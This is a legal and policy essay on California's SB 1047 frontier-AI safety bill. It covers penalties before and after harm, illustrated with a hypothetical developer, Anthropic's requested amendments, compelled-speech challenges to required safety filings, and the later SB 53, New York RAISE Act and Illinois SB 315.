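Under the February text, the Attorney General has to sue and can seek up to $20 million, which is 10 percent of $200 million. The court can order Larkmoor to write a protocol only if there is an imminent danger. Under the July text, the maximum penalty is $15 million, and the Attorney General may decide not to sue. Under the enrolled text, there is no penalty unless the violation itself amounts to an imminent risk or threat, but the court can order Larkmoor to write a protocol and follow it.

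Suppose that in December criminals use the model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If Larkmoor's violation caused the death, the enrolled text allows a penalty of up to $15 million. If another violation by Larkmoor in 2027 also causes harm, the limit is 30 percent, or $45 million.

If a violation caused any injury, theft or property damage, however small, a penalty was possible even if no critical harm had occurred.

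Causation would have been harder to prove. The Attorney General would have had to show that a protocol would have led Larkmoor to test for this kind of misuse, that the tests would have revealed the problem, and that Larkmoor would have fixed it. Larkmoor could have replied that the criminals would have succeeded anyway, perhaps with another company's model. Under the July text, the state would not have had to prove any of this, because skipping the protocol was enough.

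The bill did not define a "subsequent violation" either. If Larkmoor had skipped the protocol and failed to assess the model before release, and both failures had contributed to the death, the state might have counted two violations and sought $15 million for the first and $45 million for the second. Larkmoor would have argued that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after a court has ruled on an earlier one. The bill set no limit on a developer's total penalties.

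Both the February and enrolled texts directed courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery of a penalty. If Larkmoor had tried to avoid liability by placing its model in a subsidiary with no assets, the parent company could have owed the $15 million. The enrolled text also voided contract terms that shifted liability for violations to customers in exchange for access to a model, so Larkmoor could not have used its terms of service to make the hospital pay.

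### What remained of enforcement before harm

The August amendments removed most of the penalties developers could face before any harm occurred, but kept the penalty for imminent risk, court orders for any violation, and fines for auditors and operators of computing clusters. The common summary that they removed enforcement before harm is therefore too broad.

An imminent risk comes before harm, but the enrolled text did not define "imminent". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a hazardous waste case, the US Supreme Court read the word to mean a threat that is present now, even if its effects come later. A California court would not have had to follow that reading, but it shows how a penalty before harm might have worked. If Larkmoor left its weights on an unprotected server and a criminal group copied them, the state could have argued that the threat already existed, whether or not the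 group had used them.

The skipped protocol is a harder case because a missing document may not endanger anybody. The Attorney General would have needed evidence that the model was dangerous, and the best evidence would normally have been Larkmoor's own tests. A developer that tested its model, found a serious danger and released it anyway would therefore have been easier to penalise than one that never tested.

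According to Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), developers faced no civil penalties without harm or imminent risk, but a court could issue an injunction before a critical harm occurred. For example, the court could order a developer to repair an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute the model commercially.

Courts would still have decided whether to grant such orders under the ordinary rules of equity, which favour the state somewhat. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court set out the test for cases where a public body seeks to stop violations of a law that expressly provides for injunctions. If the public body shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing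 that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the court then compares the harm on both sides.

The Attorney General would ask the court to order Larkmoor to produce a protocol and to stop sales until it had one. Proving the violation would be easy, because the bill required developers to publish their protocols and Larkmoor has published none. Larkmoor might show that a halt would cost it millions of dollars a week and cut off hospitals that rely on the model. The court might then let sales continue and give Larkmoor 30 days to produce a protocol, unless there was evidence of serious danger.

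An injunction, however, would have made Larkmoor do in January what it should have done a year earlier, with no penalty for the delay. The risk of being held in contempt would have given Larkmoor a strong reason to obey the order. But before an order existed, a company that expected no harm would have had little financial reason to comply until the Attorney General noticed the violation.

California's unfair competition law, which the bill left in force, might have filled part of this gap. It treats a violation of almost any other law in the course of business as an unlawful practice and requires no proof of injury, so the Attorney General could probably have used it against a developer that skipped the required protocol. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, which would have been trivial if a court counted only one violation, although courts have some freedom in how they count.

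Operators of computing clusters could be fined whether or not harm occurred. An operator that failed to identify its customers or keep the required records faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. An operator that rented Larkmoor its $150 million of computing without any checks would have risked a first fine of about 0.03 percent of that revenue. Its exposure under the February text was less certain, because the only penalty was a percentage of the cost of developing "the covered model". If that meant the customer's model, the operator could have owed $20 million.

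Auditors could also be fined before any harm occurred, including for lying in a report. The wrong cross-reference in their penalty clause, described earlier in connection with false filings, also exposed them to a fine for breaching the developers' duty to publish audit reports, which auditors themselves did not have. This fine required no proof of intent.

### Anthropic's requests

The best-known argument for moving enforcement to after harm came from a company that the bill would have regulated. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised support if the Legislature made all of its proposed amendments. The company left open whether it would support the bill if the Legislature made only some of them.

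Anthropic agreed with the bill's aims. It expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and did not believe private companies had adequate incentives to manage the risk. But it objected to the state's power to judge a company's protocol and seek large penalties over it before any harm had occurred.

Anthropic based much of its argument on experience with its own voluntary equivalent of a protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic reasoned that if the people who wrote such a policy could not foresee how it would work, state agencies with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and companies would then have to spend money on the wrong precautions.

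Anthropic called its alternative *deterrence*. Every developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a protocol but could decide its contents. If shortcomings in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Developers would then have a reason to find out which precautions work, and could change their protocols faster than a regulator could change its rules.

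Courts do not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist plans an attack on one of its machines, so making AI developers share liability for someone else's crime needs a justification. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent such misuse, whereas a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse destructive tasks. Developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

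Anthropic's deterrence approach would have kept enforcement before harm for three failings: not developing, publishing or implementing a protocol; making materially false statements about one; and creating an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. Under the enrolled bill's main penalty clause, only the last could bring a penalty before harm. The bill therefore became more lenient on penalties than Anthropic had asked, but it remained stricter on injunctions because a court could enforce every duty.

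The table compares the main requests with the enrolled text.

| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to the three failings | Penalties limited further; injunctions not limited |
| After a catastrophe, consider the quality of the protocol in judging reasonable care | Met, and not only after a catastrophe |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but an existing agency received some of its powers |
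| Let that agency raise the computing threshold | Agency could raise or lower it |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Replace filing of the protocol with publication of a redacted copy | Met, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Replace deletion of weights with secure storage of a few copies | Neither remedy listed |
| Remove the rules on uniform prices | Met |
| Remove the duty of computing clusters to identify customers | Not met |
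| Allow 15 days for reporting safety incidents | Not met; still 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower rules to direct employees and to protocol violations or false statements | Not met |
| Remove the catch-all entry from the list of critical harms | Not met |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported Wiener saying that the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, and Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes his view that they had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others". His claim was fair for the penalties and the Division, though Anthropic did not get every change it had called substantial.

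In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, the day before the last floor amendments, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had proposed. It believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It had promised stronger support if the bill included all the amendments it proposed.

In its letter, Anthropic identified two ways the bill still allowed enforcement before harm. The first was injunctions, which it called narrower than the earlier powers but still "a vector for overreach". The second, less direct, was auditing. The Government Operations Agency could not dictate what a protocol contained, but it could issue binding rules for auditors, who had to assess compliance with every duty, including the duty of reasonable care. Developers had to undergo the audit but did not have to follow its recommendations.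 Anthropic did not expect this arrangement to produce unnecessary enforcement, but found the language ambiguous enough to be worrying.

The worry was reasonable, but a regulator would have needed several steps to put pressure on a developer. If the Agency's rules had required auditors to check for one kind of testing and Larkmoor had used another, its auditor might have reported noncompliance. Larkmoor would then have had to publish a redacted copy of the report, and the Attorney General might have asked for an injunction. The court would still have had to decide for itself whether Larkmoor had taken reasonable care. Without harm or imminent risk, Larkmoor would have faced an order to change its testing, but no penalty under the bill's main clause.

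Anthropic also credited the bill with clarifying existing tort law so that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, which somewhat overstated the bill's effect. The enrolled text listed the quality of the protocol as a consideration in deciding whether a developer had exercised the care "required in Section 22603". The bill itself created that duty, and only the Attorney General could sue under that part of the bill. Victims could still have brought ordinary negligence claims, and their lawyers would surely have cited the list, but no provision required a court to apply it to those claims.

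### The case against waiting

Some people concerned about AI risk reacted badly to Anthropic's July letter. The forum comment *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* asks whether the letter was genuine and calls its sentence about "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" particularly concerning. The reaction is understandable, because a penalty imposed after a catastrophe such as a pandemic does not help the victims. But that sentence alone leaves out the three failings for which Anthropic would have kept enforcement before harm.

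The privacy committee's June analysis includes a more general version of the objection. It quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, warning that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". The institute argued that AI develops faster than policy, that nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and that models spread quickly. Its argument supports having rules in place before a disaster, and the enrolled bill would have put them there. The argument does not by itself show that breaking those rules should bring penalties before anyone is hurt.

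The case for penalties before any harm depends on what a company would do without them. Suppose that writing and following a protocol would cost Larkmoor $5 million. Under the July text, if Larkmoor thought it had an even chance of being caught and paying the full $15 million, its expected penalty would be $7.5 million, so complying would save it money. Under the enrolled text, if it saw a 1 percent chance that the missing protocol would lead to harm the state could prove, the expected value of the same penalty would be only $150,000, far less than the cost of complying.

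Damages change this calculation. If the harm came to $500 million and Larkmoor had to pay for all of it, a 1 percent chance would add $5 million to its expected costs, just enough to favor compliance. So Anthropic was right that liability can deter much more than the penalty. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the harm came to $5 billion and Larkmoor had $1 billion, its expected loss would be $10 million against an expected harm of $50 million, and the gap would widen with greater harm. Insurance might cover part of the gap, but the bill did not require any.

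Liability also does little to deter a company that dismisses or underestimates the risk, so the companies least worried about catastrophe would have had the weakest reason to write a careful protocol. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that honest sceptics could decline to guard against dangers they thought imaginary and face liability if they were wrong, but the public would also be harmed if they were wrong.

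Penalties before harm also have a drawback, as Anthropic argued. If the state penalised Larkmoor for using the wrong tests when nobody knew which tests were right, the company might abandon a better method to satisfy the regulator. This objection applies to judging a protocol's content. It hardly applies to a company that has no protocol or ignores its own, since the state can establish either failing without deciding which tests work best. Anthropic's July proposal made this distinction, but the August amendments did not.

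## Constitutional questions about compelled safety statements

No court ruled on SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required companies to assess in writing how dangerous their products might be and to publish some of what they wrote. As the bill was reaching the Governor in August and September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of two other California laws that required companies to write reports. Those opinions are the best guide to how a challenge to SB 1047 might have gone.

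### Whether the Constitution explains any amendment

The people who changed the bill gave practical reasons, not constitutional ones. The two main committee analyses, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), do not justify any amendment on constitutional grounds. Neither does Calvin's overview of the August amendments or the announcement by Wiener's office. The digest of the California Legislature's enrolled text mentions one constitutional rule, which requires a law that restricts access to public records to explain why. It applied because the bill restricted access to protocols and audit reports.

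Opponents came closer to a constitutional argument. CalChamber argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety, which might have led to a claim that federal law displaced the bill. The enrolled bill addressed that possibility by providing that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. The Chamber of Progress complained to the Senate committee that the bill "forces model developers to engage in speculative fiction" about imagined threats. This complaint could have supported a free speech claim against requiring developers to discuss dangers they do not believe in, but the Chamber of Progress used it to argue that the requirements were unworkable.

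The dates also make it unlikely that the rulings influenced the drafters. Wiener's office announced the main August changes on the 15th, a day before the first ruling, and the second ruling came after both houses had finished with the bill. The floor amendments of 22 August could have responded to the first ruling, but they kept the duty to assess possible harms, the one most vulnerable under that ruling.

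### The tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. If a law compels speech on a particular subject, courts usually apply *strict scrutiny*. The state must show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive measure would serve it, and few laws survive.

Courts are more lenient when a business has to give its customers facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule that lawyers who advertised that clients would pay no fee unless they won also had to state that losing clients might owe court costs. The Court reasoned that the rule required "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, was reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception, and did not burden lawyers unduly. The Ninth Circuit later extended this test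 to disclosures about health and safety. If a compelled commercial statement does not qualify, the state can still defend it under *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

A rule requiring Larkmoor to publish the number of operations used to train its model would almost certainly pass the *Zauderer* test, while one requiring it to declare AI a threat to human survival would face strict scrutiny and fail. The filings in SB 1047 are between these two cases.

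A statement can be true and still be controversial. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a cancer warning that California required for the weedkiller glyphosate because it made sellers repeat one side of a disputed question. One international agency had classified glyphosate as a probable cause of cancer, but most regulators disagreed.

The Senate committee answered the Chamber of Progress by pointing out that industry leaders and prominent researchers had themselves warned of extinction from AI. This argument helps SB 1047 less than it might seem to, because although the warnings were a good reason to take the risk seriously, other experts disagreed and the risk was still controversial.

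### Two rulings as the bill passed

NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. The act required businesses to write an impact assessment for each such service, covering matters such as whether it might expose children to harmful content, and a plan to reduce the risk. On 16 August 2024, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith wrote for a three-judge panel that affirmed the part of an injunction covering these assessments and vacated the rest.

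The panel's reasoning would have worried anyone defending SB 1047. It found that the requirement "clearly compels speech by requiring covered businesses to opine on potential harm to children," according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2024). The panel applied strict scrutiny and, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, concluded that the requirement "falls well short" of that standard. California had stressed that the reports were confidential, but the panel replied that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government receives the speech.

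NetChoice also won without waiting for the state to enforce the law against a particular company. Courts are usually reluctant to strike down a law before it is enforced, and the Supreme Court had reinforced that reluctance in July in *Moody v. NetChoice*. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the panel could still proceed because every covered business had the same duty to assess the risk. SB 1047's duty to assess possible harms was equally uniform, so a trade association could probably have challenged it before Larkmoor filed any statements.

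The panel objected to making businesses assess a particular kind of risk. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the panel's complaint that businesses had to measure and disclose the risk that children would be "exposed to disfavored speech online." The state was making companies judge the content of speech, and to some extent suppress it. A ruling against every compulsory opinion about risk would reach far beyond children's services. According to Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024), 18 of the 20 states with consumer privacy laws require assessments of high-risk uses of data.

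Groups on both sides read the ruling narrowly. The privacy organisation EPIC, which had urged the court to uphold the act, wrote in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) that the act's flaw was that it directed companies to evaluate how their handling of data might lead children to harmful content. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed the ruling in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, but added that privacy rules unrelated to content are often constitutional.

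The same three judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* on 4 September, the day after the date on SB 1047's enrolled text. The case concerned AB 587, a California law that required social media companies to report to the state twice a year on their terms of service. According to the opinion, as reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, companies had to explain any policies they had on five topics: hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give statistics on the posts they had flagged under each topic.

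The trial judge applied the *Zauderer* test and refused an injunction, as AEI recounts, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). According to the court's staff summary, the reports compelled non-commercial speech based on its content, and the state had probably not tailored the requirement narrowly enough. Gazetteer SF's *X court win guts California's modest attempt to curb hate speech, disinformation* quotes the objection that a company had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State."

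Two further points in the opinion matter for safety protocols. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports the court's view that a company's beliefs do not become commercial speech merely because the company wrote them into a policy. The court also suggested narrower rules, such as requiring companies to disclose whether they moderated certain categories, without having to define them, or to provide a sample of removed posts. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement to report on the listed topics, but the duty to post terms of service stayed in force.

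### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The most direct test of an AI disclosure law so far concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the law took its trade secrets, compelled its speech and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge denied xAI a preliminary injunction, so the law stayed in force. The decision was preliminary and does not bind other courts. It also concerned facts about what a developer had already done, so it would do more to defend the test records SB 1047 required than to defend predictions of harm.

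In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in Sacramento ruled in August 2025 against a California law on deceptive AI-made election material, which had allowed parody only if it carried a prominent label. The label interrupted the speaker's political expression. SB 1047 did not attach a message to anyone's speech, so the case has little bearing on the bill's filings.

Two climate laws are a closer comparison. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires them to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the risk reports while it considered an appeal, but let the emissions reports go ahead. It did not explain the difference. Judges probably see a risk report as closer to opinion than a report of measured emissions. The same distinction would separate the officer's assessment of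 harms in SB 1047 from the test records.

### The finding that a model is not hazardous

Larkmoor's best argument against the early certification would have been that it required a prediction about an unbuilt model rather than a statement of fact. The state's best reply would have been that the certification was voluntary, since a developer certified its model as safe only to be exempt from other duties, much as a charity describes its activities to obtain a tax exemption.

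The Constitution limits the state's power to require speech as a condition of receiving benefits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. But that condition applied to the groups' beliefs outside the funded programme, whereas SB 1047's certification covered only the model that would receive the exemption, so the state would probably have won a constitutional challenge.

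California's constitutional position was weaker under the 5 June wording, which seemed to require a filing even from a developer whose model had failed the tests and who gained nothing by filing. The state could still have argued that the filing consisted mainly of methods and results.

### The assessment of possible harms

The yearly filing was more vulnerable to challenge, because every version required an officer to describe the "nature and magnitude" of possible harms. Larkmoor could have argued that, as in *NetChoice*, the state was forcing a company to give its opinion on a disputed danger, whether or not it thought the danger was real. The statement advertised nothing, so after *X Corp.* a court might not have treated it as commercial speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state would easily have shown a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have had trouble explaining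 why it needed an opinion when it could have demanded the records of tests and results that developers already had to keep.

The state's best argument is that SB 1047 concerned weapons, attacks and crimes, not the risk of exposure to speech at issue in *NetChoice*. No company would have had to decide which ideas were harmful. Larkmoor could also have reached its own conclusion, including that the risk was negligible. The federal Clean Air Act has long required operators of chemical plants to file plans with worst-case accident scenarios. An AI developer's assessment of its own product looks more like those plans than like a report on hate speech.

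Two entries in the bill's list of critical harms complicate this reply. One, on cyberattacks, included a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack, so an officer would sometimes have had to judge whether text was dangerous. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

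The catch-all entry left developers to decide which other harms were severe enough to count. In *NetChoice*, the panel had criticised California for "delegating the controversial question" of what might harm children to companies, a passage AEI quotes. The state could reply that SB 1047's three specific entries, unlike the children's law, gave developers a measure of severity.

The narrower reading of *NetChoice* seems right, because the panel objected to the kind of risk that companies had to report. On that reading, the bill's assessment of harms might have survived, probably under intermediate scrutiny, but it was still the part of the bill that a court was most likely to strike down.

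### The statement of compliance

A bare statement that a company has obeyed the law raises fewer constitutional difficulties. Businesses routinely certify compliance with tax, environmental and securities rules. The certifying officer's account of how they had checked compliance would also have been factual. A developer that thought the bill's standards foolish could have said so publicly and still truthfully certified that it met them.

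In response, Larkmoor could have argued that "compliance" meant having taken reasonable care, a legal conclusion on which lawyers might disagree. It could also have pointed out that the statement contained the disputed assessments. The second point is stronger, but it would not necessarily have invalidated the whole filing. California courts can remove an invalid provision if the remainder works on its own and the Legislature would have wanted to keep it. The enrolled text put the assessment of harms, the assessment of the protocol's weaknesses and the description of the officer's checks in three separate paragraphs, so a court could have removed the first two and still required Larkmoor to file the third.

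### The published protocol

The protocol mostly described what the company would do, and the company chose most of the contents. Customers might reasonably want this information before buying access to a model, so the state could have argued for the *Zauderer* test. It could also have cited AB 587, which still requires social media companies to post their terms of service.

Larkmoor could have replied that the protocol was more than a list of procedures, because it had to explain when Larkmoor would shut a model down and how its tests accounted for the possibility that outsiders would modify the model to cause a critical harm. A company that considered such harms far-fetched would have had to publish a document treating them as a serious possibility. The limits on redaction would not have let Larkmoor remove a passage simply because it disagreed with the premise. Under *X Corp.*, a belief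 does not become commercial speech just because it appears in a company policy.

The state's argument seems better. Larkmoor could have written in the same protocol that it considered the risk remote, and a promise to test a product is very different from a definition of extremism.

Whether a filing is public or confidential affects the constitutional analysis. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a duty to report investment holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the agency would receive the reports. A confidential filing does not force a company to address the public in words it would not choose. The Ninth Circuit gave confidentiality less weight in *NetChoice*, but a court could still consider it when measuring the burden on the company.

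The *Zauderer* test rests on the value of information to customers, who learn nothing from a confidential filing. Publication therefore made this lenient test easier for the state to claim, though it also increased the burden on developers. The officer's statement went only to the Attorney General, so it did not inform customers. The state also could not have promised to keep it private, because the bill's exemption from public records requests did not cover it.

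### Vague standards and a criminal penalty

The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process forbids laws so unclear that people must guess what they mean or officials can enforce them as they please. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said judges should apply this rule most strictly to laws that carry criminal penalties or affect speech, and more leniently to civil rules for businesses.

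In June, the coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the bill imposed "vague and impractical" requirements with "potential criminal liability." This was a sensible complaint about drafting but a weak constitutional argument. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an officer who honestly misjudged what a court would call "reasonable" would not have been guilty. Courts also often treat a knowledge requirement as curing vagueness.

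A law can be constitutional even if its standard is uncertain. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under an antitrust law that judged business conduct by its reasonableness. Justice Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree.

The February standard for the safety finding was more doubtful. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision that made judges estimate the danger of an imagined typical version of a crime. The Court distinguished this from applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody had actually done. Larkmoor's lawyers could have compared the imagined crime to the February text, under which a developer making the finding had to judge a model that had not been built, including as altered by strangers.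 But the state would have had a strong defence, because a developer unsure of the answer could accept the ordinary duties and make no finding.

### The officer's privilege against self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. Companies have no such right, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an officer must hand over company records even if they incriminate him. Writing a new statement is different from handing over an old one, because *Curcio v. United States* (1957) protects the keeper of a company's records from having to give incriminating testimony of his own.

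The privilege against self-incrimination would seldom have mattered under SB 1047, because breaching a developer's duties was not a crime. An officer who admitted that his company had skipped a test would have exposed the company to a lawsuit without exposing himself to prosecution. He would have had more reason to worry if the skipped test had led to a death and a prosecutor was considering a manslaughter charge.

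A previous lie could also have created a self-incrimination problem. Suppose Larkmoor's chief technology officer lied in November 2026 about the simulated attack on a power grid, and an honest account of the testing a year later would reveal the lie. The privilege would not entitle him to lie again, but it might entitle him to refuse to sign. The duty to file fell on the company, and the bill accepted the signature of any more senior officer, so the chief executive could check the evidence and sign instead. The bill therefore did not force any particular person to testify.

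### Effects of the June and August changes

| Problem | June amendments | August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled finding of safety | Removed along with the exemption | No change |
| Compelled assessment of harms | Worse: every developer with a covered model in use had to file one | Little change: same subject, but the wording now openly asked for "an assessment" |
| Compelled protocol | Little change: still a filing with the Division | Mixed: publication added a burden but strengthened the case for the lenient test |
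| Vagueness | Eased: no more judging how close a model came to a hazardous capability | Eased further: the familiar standard of reasonable care, and no perjury clause |
| Self-incrimination | Slightly worse: officers had to describe their own checks | Slightly eased: no perjury clause, though other laws on false documents remained |

The amendments therefore did most to address vagueness, the weaker constitutional objection, and little to protect the assessment of harms, the part most exposed to challenge. The drafters could have reduced that risk by asking developers to send the Attorney General their test methods and results instead of the officer's assessment, which would have resembled the narrower disclosures the Ninth Circuit suggested in *X Corp.* But the state would have lost the officer's own view of how the protocol might fail, and after August it would have had no specialist office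 to judge this from the raw results.

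## What later state laws reused

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with the parts legislators had rewritten that summer. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that had no safety determination or officer's certification but restored penalties for violations that hadn't hurt anyone. New York and Illinois then passed laws based on the same text.

### The reasons for the veto

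Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill's criteria did not include whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and its strict standards applied to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also wanted any solution to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

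Newsom's veto message does not mention certifications. It mentions the Board of Frontier Models once, when summarising the bill, as a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". That overstated the Board's role, but Newsom did not criticise the Board. On enforcement he agreed with Wiener, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that the consequences for bad actors had to be clear and enforceable. He might have objected to the Frontier Model Division or the perjury clause had the drafters not removed both in August.

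After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In its final report in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that third parties assess their models, so that the public would not depend on the companies' own accounts. SB 53 put parts of the report into law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

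The new law did not resolve Newsom's main objection. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and replaces the $100 million cost test with a test of company size. Most duties fall on a *large frontier developer*, one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its opening findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

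### Six parts in three laws

SB 53 was also Wiener's bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (the law firm Wiley, 2026). The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard.

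The later laws replace SB 1047's "critical harm" with a shared definition of *catastrophic risk*, which sets the casualty threshold that SB 1047 left open. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a type the laws list.

The table compares each law with SB 1047, part by part. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois column on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

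| Part of SB 1047 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety finding before training | No | No | No |
| Officer's certification of compliance | No | No | No |
| Perjury clause | No; civil ban on false statements, § 22757.12(e) | No; same ban, § 1421(4) | No; same ban, section 10(f) |
| Dedicated office | No | Yes, inside the Department of Financial Services, § 1420(16) | No |
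| State body that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services, §§ 22757.12–13 | The new office, §§ 1422 and 1428 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with some also going to the Attorney General, sections 10, 15 and 18 |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028, section 10(d) |
| Penalty without harm | Yes, § 22757.15 | Yes, § 1427 | Yes, section 25 |
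| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### Safety findings and officers' signatures

The later state laws reuse SB 1047's safety and security protocol as the *frontier AI framework*, a document that a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds resemble the earlier concept of a hazardous capability, but the developer sets them itself, and no statutory duty depends on whether a model crosses them. The laws do not require a developer to decide whether its model is safe before training it, and finding a model harmless does not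 release the developer from its duties.

Under SB 53, the first report a developer must make on a particular model is a transparency report, published before or at release. A large frontier developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Suppose Larkmoor and its affiliates earned $600 million in 2025. Larkmoor would need a published framework that covers its model, but it could train the model from February to September 2026 without telling anyone what it expected the model to be able to do. The published summaries deal with the same disputed dangers as the officer's assessment in SB 1047, so they may raise the same question about compelled speech.

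SB 1047 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The later laws have no such prohibition, and a release violates them only if it violates the developer's own framework. If Larkmoor's framework rules out releasing any model that can complete the simulated attack on a power grid, releasing one would violate the law. If the framework only promises that senior staff will review the results, Larkmoor could release the same model without violating the law, as long as senior staff reviewed the results and approved the release.

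The state also cannot easily punish a weak framework. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten subjects, so even a thin approach can comply. New York requires slightly more, a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Larkmoor could apparently drop its rule about power grids on 1 October, release the model on 15 October, and publish the new framework and its justification on 31 October.

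None of the later state laws requires an officer to certify that the company has complied. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but no particular person has to sign it. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, which covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but not the safety of its models.

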